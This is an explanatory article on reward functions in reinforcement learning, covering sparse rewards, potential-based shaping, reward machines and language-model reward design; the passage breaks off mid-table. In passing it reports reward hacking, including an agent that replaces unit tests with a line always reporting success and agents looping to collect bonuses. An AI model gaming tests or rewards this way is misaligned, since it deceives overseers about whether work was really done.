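# How rewards are specified for reinforcement learning agents: fixed specifications and designs by language models

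## Reward functions and the problem of writing one

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, its environment changes, and a piece of code called the reward function turns what happened into a number, the reward. Training pushes the agent towards behaviour that earns higher rewards. The agent usually has no other information about what its designers want, so a mistake in the reward function tends to make it behave in ways they didn't intend.

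Writing a reward function is easy for a board game, where a win can earn 1 and a loss 0, but it is usually hard for a robot hand or a walking machine. Some designers fix the structure of the reward before training, often in a mathematical form they can prove something about. More recently, researchers have used large language models (programs trained on text that can also write code) to draft a reward and revise it based on the results of training.

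### States, actions and return

The usual mathematical model of the agent and its environment is the Markov decision process. Ibrahim, Mostafa and colleagues (2024) write it as a tuple (S, A, P, R, γ) in *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications*. S is the set of states the environment can be in, and A is the set of actions open to the agent. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. R is restricted in the same way, so it can reward an agent for having opened a door ten steps ago only if the present state still shows that the door is open.

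A policy π is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards that follow from time t, each discounted by how late it comes:

G = r(t) + γ r(t+1) + γ² r(t+2) + …

With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 100 steps adds about 0.37 to the return. The Q-value Q(s, a) of a policy is the return an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows the policy from then on. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return from any state. Anyone who knew the Q-values of an optimal policy could act optimally by taking the action with the highest value in each state, and many algorithms work by estimating those values. Q-learning, one of the simplest, keeps a table of estimates. After each step it moves the entry for (s, a) part of the way towards

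r + γ max Q(s′, b),

which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action b in the next state.

### The key, the door and the goal

DoorKey, a small grid world in the MiniGrid library, illustrates the difficulty. An agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and walk to a green goal square on the other side. Farama Foundation's *Door Key*, the official description of the task, lists seven actions, of which five matter: turn left, turn right, move forward, pick up, and toggle, which opens the door. The agent sees only a 7×7 patch of squares. It receives no reward for picking up the key or opening the door. At the goal it receives 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken / step limit). *Sample-efficient Neuro-symbolic Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the limit as ten times the area of the grid. That is 640 steps on the 8×8 grid, so an agent that finishes in 40 receives 0.94.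 The reward can be treated as roughly 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else.

A reward of this kind, which an agent earns only at rare events, is called a sparse reward. An untrained agent acts more or less at random, and every reward it receives is 0 until it first reaches the goal. If the Q-table also starts at 0, the target in the formula above is 0 + γ × 0, so no entry changes, even when the agent picks up the key or opens the door. The first success changes only the entry for the final step. The entries for earlier steps change on later visits, as the value spreads backwards from the goal.

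An agent can take a very long time to succeed for the first time. *Efficient exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks* (2017) illustrates this with a chain of states in which one of two actions moves the agent forward, the other ends the episode (one attempt at the task), and only the last state carries a reward. If reaching the last state takes n correct moves, a random agent succeeds in an episode with probability 1 in 2ⁿ. Ten moves take about a thousand episodes on average, and twenty take about a million. The common ways of mixing random actions into a learned policy don't help much. *Generalization and Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2014) describes a similar chain on which they also need exponentially many episodes.

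DoorKey is more forgiving than the chain because a wrong move wastes a step but does not end the attempt. The size of the grid still matters a great deal, though. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, trained agents for 3,000 episodes with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that improves the policy in small steps. When rewarded only for reaching the goal, the agents ended up solving the 5×5 grid 99.8% of the time and the 8×8 grid 2.3% of the time. The rules are the same on both grids, but early in training agents reach the goal by chance less often on the larger one.

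The obvious remedy is to reward progress along the way. Wang and colleagues cite a bonus of 0.2 for picking up the key as an example of common practice. With hand-written bonuses, their agents solved the 8×8 grid every time.

But bonuses also change what the agent is learning to do. Suppose a designer adds 0.4 every time the door opens, not just the first time. An agent that opens and shuts the door forever, opening it every second step, then has a return of about 20 at γ = 0.99, compared with less than 2 for finishing the task promptly. Designers can rule out such loops by deriving the extra reward from a potential function, which assigns a number to each state, but most everyday bonuses do not have that form.

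### The reward and the task score

The agent trains on the reward, but the designer judges the trained policy by a separate task score, which some papers call fitness. In DoorKey, this score might be the share of episodes in which the agent reaches the goal, regardless of any bonuses it collected on the way.

Reward hacking occurs when an agent earns a high reward without doing what the designer wanted. *Reward Function Design*, an online essay, gives the example of an agent rewarded for writing code that passes its unit tests (small programs that check other programs). The agent can score highly by replacing the tests with a line that always reports success.

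Wang and colleagues found an example in DoorKey. A language model had written a reward that included 0.02 for every step forward, and the agent learned to walk in circles, reaching the goal only about 5% of the time. At γ = 0.99, an agent that walks indefinitely and turns on every fourth step has a return of about 1.5 from walking alone. Reaching the goal gives a reward of less than 1 and ends the episode, so the agent can collect no more reward for walking. The agent had therefore learned behavior that was close to optimal for the reward it was given.

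The opposite failure is a reward that matches the designer's wishes but is too sparse to learn from. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes reward design as a trade-off between rewards that are easy to optimize and rewards that are well aligned with the designer's intent.

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned this into a formal problem. They take as given a learning agent, a set of reward functions it could use, a distribution of environments, and a fitness function F that scores the agent's history in an environment. The optimal reward function is the one that gives the highest expected fitness when the agent learns from it. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, use a version that scores the finished policy. Writing A(R) for the policy that learning algorithm A produces under reward R, the problem is to

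choose R to maximize F(A(R)).

A reward function can be scored on the agent's whole history or only on its final policy. Scoring the whole history favors reward functions that help the agent learn quickly, because it counts the mistakes made during learning, which scoring only the final policy ignores.

In both versions, R affects the score only through the learner, so the best reward need not be F itself. A perfect learner with unlimited time could do no better than to train on F, but real learners have limited time and computing power. In *Strong Mitigation*, Bratman, Singh and colleagues describe a well-chosen reward as a way to make up for such limits.

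Singh and colleagues showed the effect in a 6×6 grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent gained a point of fitness for every step on which it was not hungry. Water brought no fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat, so water plays the same role here as the key in DoorKey. They tried 3,240 reward functions, each assigning a number to each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst, over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. Many of them beat every reward based on hunger alone, and all that did penalized thirst. Fitness peaked at a penalty of 0.04, and rewards that made quenching thirst too attractive kept the agent from eating.

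That experiment was an exhaustive search, which is feasible when a reward consists of four numbers but not when it has many parts. Others looked for methods that needed less computation. *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* (Niekum, Barto and Spector, 2010) evolved reward functions as small programs, keeping and recombining those from which agents learned best. Policy gradient for reward design, described in a survey by Ibrahim and colleagues, gives the reward adjustable parameters and shifts them, while the agent is running, in the direction that raises the designer's own objective. In each case, a person first had to decide what the search could vary, whether that was a table of numbers, a set of program parts or a list of parameters.

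### How people write rewards

Most designers use none of these methods. Ma and colleagues cite a survey in which 92% of researchers and practitioners reported designing rewards by manual trial and error, and 89% said their rewards were suboptimal. Booth, Knox and colleagues reported the survey in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*. Its 24 respondents worked in the AI research divisions of two large companies or at two US universities, and all had designed a reward within the past year.

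The 92% figure is correct, since 22 of the 24 respondents had used trial and error. The 89% figure doesn't match any of the survey's published answers. The nearest question asked whether respondents had seen suboptimal behaviour after training, and four said no, which leaves 20 of 24, or 83%. That figure may include problems not caused by the reward, since 11 respondents reported changing the learning algorithm or its settings in response. Seven had caught the agent using a loophole in the reward. The sample is so small that the exact percentages hardly matter, but the reliance on trial and error is hard to dispute.

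Booth and colleagues watched 30 people trained in reinforcement learning, most of them graduate students, spend an hour on a version of the food-and-water task. Each had to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings. Only 14 submitted a reward whose optimal policy was right for every placement of the food and water. Another 11 submitted rewards that worked for the easy placements but failed when the food and water were far apart. All but one of the 30 participants added rewards beyond the plain task score, although every algorithm on offer could learn from the score alone.

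The most common mistake was to rank states by how good they seemed and forget that rewards add up. One participant gave 1 for being fed and not thirsty, −1 for being hungry and thirsty, and 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty. These rewards make it optimal to stand at the water and drink forever, because 0.3 on every step adds up to more than an occasional 1 that takes many steps at −1 to reach.

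A designer who uses trial and error with one algorithm may also end up with a reward that suits only that algorithm. Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid at least in the easy placements, 15 had discarded a reward that did much better than their final choice under at least one of three standard algorithms. In a separate experiment, Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 rewards by the task score they led to. Changing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 produced an almost unrelated ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.07, where 1 would mean an identical order. When they trained PPO agents on 107 rewards that the participants had written, the best was the plain task score. Singh and colleagues' apparently conflicting result came from agents that used Q-learning in a continuing version of the task, and the best reward depends on the learner.

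### Flexibility, guarantees and evaluation

Since no reward is best for every learner and every task, comparing ways of writing rewards makes more sense than comparing individual rewards. One basis for comparison is flexibility, meaning which tasks a method can express and how much work it takes to change a task. If the designer of DoorKey decides that the agent must also return the key to where it found it, some methods need only one more line, while others require starting again or cannot express the request at all.

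Guarantees are proven results about the behaviour that a reward leads to. A typical theorem shows that adding some extra reward leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. This is useful, but it applies only to optimal policies, and training may stop well short of one. The result also doesn't establish that the original reward was right, and if it was wrong, the optimal policies will reflect the same error after the extra reward is added.

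Evaluating a reward is the remaining problem, and probably the most awkward. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, argue that checking whether a reward is correct is as much of a problem as designing it. The direct test is to train a policy and measure its task score, which takes a full training run for each candidate, or several if results vary between runs. It also requires a trusted task score. DoorKey has one, because the agent either reaches the goal or does not. For a robot that is supposed to walk naturally, or scratch a patient's arm without hurting them, writing the score may be as hard as writing the reward.

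## Potential-based shaping and its guarantee

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance on a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal a kilometre away. Randløv's Danish magazine article *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* (1998) describes the balancing stage, in which the agent could turn the handlebars and shift its weight, and its only feedback was a penalty for falling over. It fell about 500 times, on average, before it could stay upright for 1,000 seconds.

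An untrained rider has almost no chance of reaching such a distant goal by accident, so Randløv and Alstrøm added a bonus for riding towards it, but no matching penalty for riding away. The agent learned to ride in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, because it collected the bonus while riding towards the goal and lost nothing while riding away.

Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrates the problem with a short row of states. Each step gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. If each step towards the goal also earns a bonus of 3, a step forward and a step back give a total of 2 − 1 = 1 point, so an agent that moves back and forth for long enough collects more reward than it would by reaching the goal. If each step back also loses 3 points, the same two steps give a total of −2. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999),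 in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, generalized this kind of correction and proved that it doesn't change which policies are optimal.

### The theorem and its proof

The designer gives each state a potential Φ(s), usually a higher one for states closer to success. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives the shaping reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

on top of the task's own reward R. Ng and colleagues proved that a policy is optimal under R + F exactly when it is optimal under R. Researchers call this property policy invariance. It holds for any transition probabilities, so the designer doesn't need to know how the environment works.

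The shortest proof adds up the shaping rewards along a path s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, discounting each by the time at which it arrives:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + [γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the same goes for every later term except the last. After T steps, as Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, write, the sum is

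γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

If γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, the first part shrinks to 0 as T grows. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy's return from s₀ therefore changes by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

The same argument applies from any later state and after any first action, so the shaped Q-values are Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Klassen points out that this equation holds for every policy, so the result also covers suboptimal policies. For example, a policy whose return is 0.1 below the best possible under the shaped reward is also 0.1 below the best possible under the original reward.

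A three-step version of the key-and-door task illustrates the cancellation. The agent picks up the key, opens the door and reaches the goal in one step each. The reward for reaching the goal is 1, and γ is 0.9. The potential is 0 without the key, 0.5 with the key, 0.8 once the door is open and 0 at the goal.

| Step | Shaping reward | Discounted to the start |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up the key | 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45 | 0.45 |
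| Open the door | 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.22 | 0.198 |
| Reach the goal | 0.9 × 0 − 0.8 = −0.8 | −0.648 |
| Total | | 0 |

Shaping gives the agent extra reward early and takes it back at the end. Despite the −0.8 at the goal, an agent at the open door does better by going on to the goal than by standing still. If it stands still, it receives 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.8 = −0.08 on every step, which also gives a discounted total of −0.8 over unlimited time, and it never receives the 1 for reaching the goal.

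Now suppose that the agent can also drop the key. Picking it up gives a shaping reward of 0.45, and dropping it gives 0.9 × 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, which is worth −0.45 after one step of discounting, so the loop adds nothing to the return. With a plain bonus of 0.5 for each pick-up instead, an agent that picks up and drops the key forever has a return of 0.5 / (1 − 0.81), or about 2.63. Finishing the task in three steps gives only 0.5 + 0.81 = 1.31, so the optimal policy under the plain bonus is to ignore the door.

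### When the guarantee holds

The potential must be bounded because the proof requires γ^T Φ(s_T) to vanish as T grows. Any potential on a finite set of states is bounded, so the condition only matters when there are infinitely many. For example, in an endless corridor with no task reward, all policies are equally good before shaping. With γ = 0.9 and a potential that starts at 1 and grows by a factor of 1/0.9 with each square, walking forward gives a shaping reward of 0 on every step. Standing still on the first square gives −0.1 per step, a discounted total of −1, so shaping makes walking forward better than standing still.

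When an episode ends, T is finite and the leftover term does not vanish. The usual remedy is to set the potential of every terminal state to 0. Otherwise, an agent can earn more by failing than by reaching the goal. For example, suppose a larger grid has the goal 20 steps away and a pit near the key, and falling into the pit ends the episode without a reward. At the start, the goal is worth 0.9¹⁹, or about 0.14. If the designer leaves the potential at 0.5 in the pit because the agent is still holding the key, an agent that takes the key and jumps in on its second step has a return of 0.9² × 0.5, or about 0.41. With a potential of 0 in the pit, the return is 0. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, apply the same rule when a time limit cuts an episode short.

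Devlin and Kudenko (2012) note in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* that the discount factor in F must also match the learner's. If the designer of the key task leaves γ out of F, the agent earns a reward of 0.5 for picking up the key and a penalty of 0.45, after discounting, for dropping it, so it gains 0.05 on each loop.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, which people often overstate. The lecture notes *Inverse RL* state precisely that if F is not potential-based, there is at least one combination of transition probabilities and task reward for which no policy that is optimal under R + F is optimal under R. Many bonuses that are not potential-based are still harmless in a particular task. For instance, the plain bonus of 0.5 is harmless if the agent cannot drop the key, because the agent collects it once and still gains by going on to the goal. The bonus becomes harmful if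 the rules change so that the agent can put the key down.

Knowing something about the environment, such as that an agent cannot walk through walls, often doesn't make more bonuses safe. Jenner and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions on which moves are possible, potential-based shaping remains the only safe addition even when the designer can rule out many transitions in advance. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterizes every change to the reward that preserves the optimal policies of a single known task.

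These results hold whether or not R is a good reward. For example, one reward made Wang and colleagues' DoorKey agent walk in circles. Adding a potential-based term to that reward would lower every policy's return from the start state by the same amount, so circling would still earn a higher return than going to the goal.

The guarantee makes the shaping part easy to change. A designer can rewrite Φ, or copy it from another task, without checking again for loops. If the agent must also return the key to where it found it, the designer has to change R and may have to add the key's original location to the state. The old potential still doesn't change which policies are optimal for the new task, although it may slow learning by steering the agent to the goal too early.

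### Shaping as a set of starting values

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, found a simpler way to describe what shaping does to a Q-learning agent. Wiewiora compared a shaped agent, whose table starts at some values Q₀(s, a), with an unshaped agent, whose table starts at Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s). Suppose both have had the same experiences so far, and now take action a in state s, receive the task reward r and land in s′. The shaped agent moves its entry in proportion to the error

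r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a).

The unshaped agent's entries are higher by Φ(s′) in the next state and by Φ(s) in the present one, so its error is

r + γ [max Q(s′, b) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)].

These are the same number, so the two tables change by equal amounts on every step and stay Φ(s) apart. Most agents choose actions by comparing the Q-values within a state, for example by taking the highest one except for an occasional random move. Adding Φ(s) to all of a state's Q-values doesn't change those comparisons, so the two agents behave identically.

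The equivalence explains why shaping helps with sparse rewards. If the Q-table for the key task starts at the potentials instead of at 0, the target for picking up the key is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The entry for that action therefore rises from 0 the first time the agent tries it, even if the agent has never reached the goal.

The equivalence also means that a poor potential can slow learning badly. Wiewiora cites results on goal-reaching tasks showing that the search for the goal can take exponentially long if Q-values start too low, but stays polynomial if they start too high, provided that actions have predictable effects. Wiewiora recommends setting the starting values directly when the table of Q-values is small. Setting a neural network's starting outputs state by state is harder, so shaping is still useful there.

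The ideal potential is the optimal value function V*, which gives the return of an optimal policy from each state. In the three-step task, V* is 0.81 without the key, 0.9 with it and 1 once the door is open. Under this potential, each correct step has a total reward of exactly 0, while wasting a step at the start has a total reward of −0.081 and dropping the key has one of −0.171. The agent can therefore tell good moves from bad by looking one step ahead. A designer who knew V* would not need to train the agent, so in practice Φ is a rough estimate of V*.

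Ng and colleagues tried such estimates on grids where each step gave a reward of −1 and a move went in the intended direction with probability 0.8, and otherwise in a random direction. Their potential was minus the distance to the goal, divided by 0.8. They also tried half this potential. In a harder version, the agent had to collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. The potential was −t(5 − n − 0.5)/5, where n is the number of subgoals completed and t is an estimate of the steps needed to reach the goal, so each flag raised the potential by a fifth of t. They report that shaping substantially reduced learning time. Later researchers have computed potentials from a reward machine, which is a finite-state machine that tracks progress through the task, or had a language model score the states.

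### The choice of potential

Even a perfect potential can fail if it does not suit the starting Q-values. Müller and Kudenko trained Q-learning agents on a 25×25 grid with V* as the potential. Agents whose Q-values started at 1 or at −1 did not learn the task within 100,000 steps. Those that started at 0 learned quickly but took a long time to settle, and a starting value of 0.01 fixed the slow settling.

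The reason lies in the first update. If all entries start at the same value Q₀, taking an action raises its entry when

r + F > (1 − γ) Q₀

and lowers it when the left side is smaller. With V* as the potential, the left side is 0 for the best move and negative for the others. A starting value of 1 makes every first attempt lower the entry, so the agent has to work through all the actions, perhaps several times. At −1, even a poor move can raise its entry, and the agent then repeats that move instead of looking for a better one.

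Müller and Kudenko correct the mismatch by adding a constant to Φ in every non-terminal state. Adding b/(γ − 1) raises each shaping reward by b, except on moves that end the episode. They set b = (1 − γ)Q₀ − r, where Q₀ is the starting Q-value and r is the reward before shaping. They tested this on a grid with γ = 0.95, a potential based on the distance to the goal, and starting Q-values of −1, 0 and 1, with five training runs of 250,000 steps per setting. When only reaching the goal gave a reward, the agents learned the optimal policy if the shift matched the starting value and failed to learn it otherwise.

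With a reward of −1 per step, the matching shift was again the only one with which agents reached the optimal policy in the time allowed, but some runs learned it almost at once while others never did. If the Q-values start at 0, the formula gives b = 1, which lowers every non-terminal potential by 20. Terminal states stay at 0, so ending an episode in any way, including by running out of time, adds 20 to the reward. Some agents kept returning to the place where the time limit had once ended an episode. The optimal policy was the same in all these tasks, and whether agents found it depended largely on a constant in the potential.

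The effect also appeared with neural networks. Müller and Kudenko used DQN, a version of Q-learning in which a network estimates the Q-values, with ten training runs per setting. In Cart Pole, the agent earns 1 for each step on which it keeps a pole upright on a moving cart. With a potential based on the pole's angle, agents learned faster than without shaping when b was 0 or negative, and barely learned at all when b was positive. In Mountain Car, the agent has to rock a car out of a valley and loses 1 per step. With the car's speed as the potential, only b = 0 and b = 1 led to reliable solutions, and b = 1, which cancels the step penalty, gave the best ones.

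Discounting can also make the shaping reward negative when the potential rises only slightly. At γ = 0.9, moving from a potential of 0.5 to 0.55 gives a shaping reward of 0.495 − 0.5 = −0.005, even though the agent has made progress. Müller and Kudenko reduce this problem by making potentials grow exponentially, so that each improvement is large relative to the current potential.

### A running humanoid

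Most tests of shaping have used grids or simple machines. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (Jeon, Heim and colleagues, 2023) tested it on a simulation of the MIT Humanoid, a two-legged robot. The arms were fixed, and the policy controlled ten leg joints. The baseline reward encouraged the robot to match a commanded speed and turning rate, and penalised jerky movement, high torque and falling. To this the team added three common terms, which reward an upright torso, a body height of 0.6 metres and symmetrical, straight legs. They added the terms either directly, as a bonus at every step, or as potentials. They trained each version ten times with PPO, using 4,096 simulated robots per run, and compared the results by the baseline reward alone.

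Potential-based shaping reached a slightly higher return slightly sooner, but its clearer advantage was consistency. At the end of training, the variance between the ten runs was 0.946 with potentials, 1.905 with direct bonuses and 2.025 with the baseline alone.

Jeon and colleagues then multiplied the weight of each extra by factors from 0.1 to 10. The agents trained with potentials performed about equally well over most of that range. For an engineer who has to tune a dozen weights, this tolerance may matter more than a small gain in speed. Agents trained with large direct bonuses pursued the bonus at the expense of running, and the bonus for an upright torso did the most harm, since a running body leans and sways. Even at the normal weights, direct bonuses had more influence on posture. The robots trained with them held their bodies at an average height of 0.596 metres, almost exactly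 the target, compared with 0.639 metres for those trained with potentials.

The experiment does not quite test the 1999 theorem, however. Training was unstable with the discount factor in the shaping term, so Jeon and colleagues left it out, and they acknowledge that this technically gives up policy invariance. A little algebra shows how much they gave up:

Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′).

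The part in square brackets is proper potential-based shaping, and the rest is a direct bonus. The learner's discount factor was 0.99, so the direct part had a weight of only 0.01, compared with 5, 2 and 1 for the three direct bonuses. This departure from potential-based shaping is small, and even at ten times the normal weight it is only 0.1.

With policies trained on the baseline reward alone, the robots ran with their legs turned inward and often failed in fast turns. Both kinds of shaping corrected this. If training had reached an optimal policy in every case, proper potentials could not have improved the gait. They probably helped by steering PPO away from a mediocre solution it would otherwise have converged to, although the small direct bonus may have contributed.

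### Advice about actions, and potentials that change

A potential over states cannot easily express advice such as "turn right here". In 2003, Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan extended the method to potentials that also depend on the action, with F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a), where a′ is the agent's next action. The same cancellation gives Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s, a). Because Φ(s, a) can differ between actions in the same state, an agent that takes the action with the highest Q′ may choose wrongly. It has to add Φ(s, a) back to Q′ before comparing actions.

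Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues (2015), in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, describe how such advice can easily discourage the behavior it is meant to encourage. An expert who wants to encourage action a in state s might set Φ(s, a) = 1 and leave Φ at 0 everywhere else. Without discounting, the agent then receives an immediate shaping reward of 0 − 1 = −1 for taking the action, unless it takes the same action in the same state again in the next step.

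Potentials can also change during training. Devlin and Kudenko showed that invariance survives if the potential of each state is the one in force when the agent arrives there:

F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t),

where t and t′ are the times of arrival at s and s′. The potential added on arriving at a state is then the same number that the next step subtracts, so the terms cancel as before. The potentials never have to settle down, and Devlin and Kudenko demonstrated this with random ones that kept changing. Wiewiora's equivalence no longer holds, though, because a table filled in before training cannot contain changes that happen later.

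Harutyunyan and colleagues combined the two extensions in an attempt to make any reward function safe to use as advice. Given an advice reward R†, their agent learns a second table of values Φ(s, a), using −R† as the reward, and uses the current entries as its potentials. Once the entries have settled, they satisfy

Φ(s, a) = −R†(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′)

on average, and rearranging this gives γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = R†(s, a). The agent therefore receives shaping rewards that match the advice on average but have the form of a potential difference.

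Harutyunyan and colleagues tried the method on a simplified bicycle problem, a 20×20 grid with a reward at the far corner and advice that gave a reward of 1 for every move right or down. Agents that received the advice as a plain bonus got worse over 100 episodes because they learned that they could keep collecting the bonus forever. When the advice was converted to potential-based form, agents learned faster than they did without advice. The researchers concluded that if Φ starts at 0, the agent can act on its shaped Q-values without adding anything back.

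That conclusion was wrong. In *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020), Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, including Harutyunyan, proved that the correction at each moment is the current Φ(s, a), not its starting value. Once the second table has converged, −Φ(s, a) is the return from the advice alone. The shaped Q-values therefore contain the task's return plus the advice's return, so an agent that acts on them still pursues the advice's return.

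The flaw did not show up in the earlier experiments because they used good advice. Behboudian and colleagues exposed it on a 2×2 grid, using an expert that gave a reward of 1 for moves away from the goal. Over 50 runs, the original method did not converge to the optimal policy, and more exploration did not help. Adding the current potential back restored the optimal policy, but good advice then slowed learning.

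Their alternative leaves the reward unchanged. The agent learns its ordinary Q-values and the advice values separately, and chooses actions by Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a), with a weight ξ that falls from 1 to 0 during training. The advice can affect where the agent explores but not its final choices. This worked on the small grid, the large grid and cart-pole. On the small grid, however, Behboudian and colleagues chose how fast ξ should fall by comparing results for each expert. The best rate was ten times slower for good advice than for bad, so a designer who doesn't know how good the advice is would have to guess.

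### Beyond potentials

Fading out the bonus can hurt performance when the agent still needs it. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied this in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which points are so rare that agents generally depend on an exploration bonus. The paper started with random network distillation (RND), which gives the agent a bonus for reaching unfamiliar screens. RND can change the optimal policy, and earlier researchers had seen agents seek out danger in the game because risky situations kept producing the bonus.

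None of the existing ways to make such a bonus safe did better than plain RND. One method lets the agent collect bonuses throughout an episode and subtracts them all at the last step. To cancel a bonus from the start of an episode of N steps, the final penalty must be 1/γ^(N−1) times as large as the bonus, or about 23,000 times for 1,000 steps at γ = 0.99. Agents trained this way never scored a point. A variant that subtracts each bonus one step after the agent receives it did better, but still significantly worse than RND. With the fading method of Behboudian and colleagues, agents did well at first, then got worse as the bonus approached 0 halfway through training, and did not recover.

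Forbes and colleagues' own method, ADOPS, keeps the bonus and corrects it only where it would change the agent's choice. The agent estimates the returns from the game and from the bonus separately. If an action is worse for the game than the current policy's average, but the bonus would make it look at least as good, ADOPS lowers the bonus just enough to prevent that. If an action is at least as good for the game as that average, but the bonus would make it look worse, ADOPS raises the bonus. One version phases in the corrections during training, which gives the estimates time to improve. It scored significantly higher than RND over 20 runs each (p = 0.038). All three tested versions of ADOPS beat the fading method.

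The total bonus under ADOPS can depend on what the agent does, which is impossible with a potential over states. This is consistent with the 1999 converse, which concerns shaping rewards that must be safe in every environment and for every task reward. ADOPS calculates its corrections from estimated returns in the specific task. Its guarantee depends on those estimates being accurate, and on the learning algorithm not settling on a policy that changing one action in one state would clearly improve. A potential function requires neither assumption and is safe even if the designer's idea of progress is completely wrong.

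## Reward machines

Potential-based shaping adds to the task's own reward, but the agent still sees only a number after each step. In most applications, someone wrote the reward function as a program, which the designer could show to the agent. In *Reward Machines*, Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) develop this idea, which they first proposed in 2018. They write the reward function as a finite-state machine, which is always in one of a limited number of states and changes state when certain events occur. An agent with access to the machine can see the task's stages and use them to learn from fewer steps in the environment.

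### States, events and rewards

The designer first chooses a set of events that matter for the task, such as "key", "door" and "goal". The labelling function L(s, a, s′) is the code that reports which of these events are true when action a takes the agent from state s to state s′. The machine reads only these reports. It has five parts:

- U, a finite set of machine states
- u₀, the machine state at the start
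- F, a set of terminal states, which end the task
- δᵤ, the transition function, which takes the present machine state and the events that are true, and gives the next machine state
- δᵣ, which gives each machine state its own reward function over s, a and s′.

In a simple reward machine, δᵣ returns a number that depends only on the machine state and the events. A simple machine is enough for the key-and-door task:

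| Machine state | Event | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ (no key yet) | key | u₁ | 0 |
| u₁ (key found) | door | u₂ | 0 |
| u₂ (door opened) | goal | finished | 1 |

Any other event leaves the machine where it is and gives a reward of 0.

Transitions can also depend on combinations of events. In an example from Toro Icarte and colleagues, an agent must deliver coffee in an office grid without stepping on decorations. Once the agent has coffee, the machine gives a reward of 1 if "office" is true and "decoration" is false. If the agent steps on a decoration, the machine moves to a terminal state without a reward. Machines can contain loops, and a machine for a task that never ends has no terminal states.

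The machine also adds memory, which an ordinary reward function lacks. Suppose that nothing in the key task is locked, the agent only has to touch the key, and the environment's state consists of the agent's position. The designer still wants the agent to visit the key, the door and the goal in that order. Stepping onto the goal should then give a reward of 1 if the agent has already visited the key and then the door, and 0 otherwise. A Markovian reward function cannot make this distinction, because s, a and s′ are the same in both cases.

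The problem disappears if the agent treats the pair (s, u) as the state, where u is the machine state. Stepping onto the goal then gives a reward of 1 in u₂ and 0 in u₀ or u₁. The next pair also depends only on the current pair and the action, because the labelling function uses only the latest step and δᵤ then determines the next machine state. The pairs therefore form an ordinary Markov decision process with more states. An open 8×8 grid has 64 × 3 = 192 pairs, not counting those in which the task is finished.

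Changing the task is often easy. If the agent must also return the key after reaching the goal, the designer adds one machine state and moves the reward of 1 to a new event, "key returned". The labelling function may be harder to design, because it must recognise that event from the latest step alone. If the key starts in a different place in each episode, either the environment's state must include the key's original square, or the machine needs separate states for each possible starting square.

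### Learning from steps in every machine state

The simplest way to train an agent with a reward machine is to run a standard algorithm on the pairs (s, u). Toro Icarte and colleagues call this the cross-product baseline. With Q-learning, the table has an entry Q(s, u, a) for each pair and action. The baseline keeps any guarantees the algorithm has, but it doesn't use the machine's structure. For example, an agent that reaches the goal before finding the key learns only that this was not worth doing in u₀.

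Their main method, counterfactual experiences for reward machines (CRM), gets more out of the same step. The agent knows s, a and s′, and it has the machine, so it can calculate what the reward and the next machine state would have been in every other machine state. It then learns from all of these results as if they had happened. For example, suppose that all Q-values start at 0, γ is 0.9, and each update moves an entry halfway to its target. An agent in u₀ steps onto the goal:

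| Machine state | Next machine state | Reward | Target | New Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ (actual) | u₀ | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 0 = 0 | 0 |
| u₁ (counterfactual) | u₁ | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 0 = 0 | 0 |
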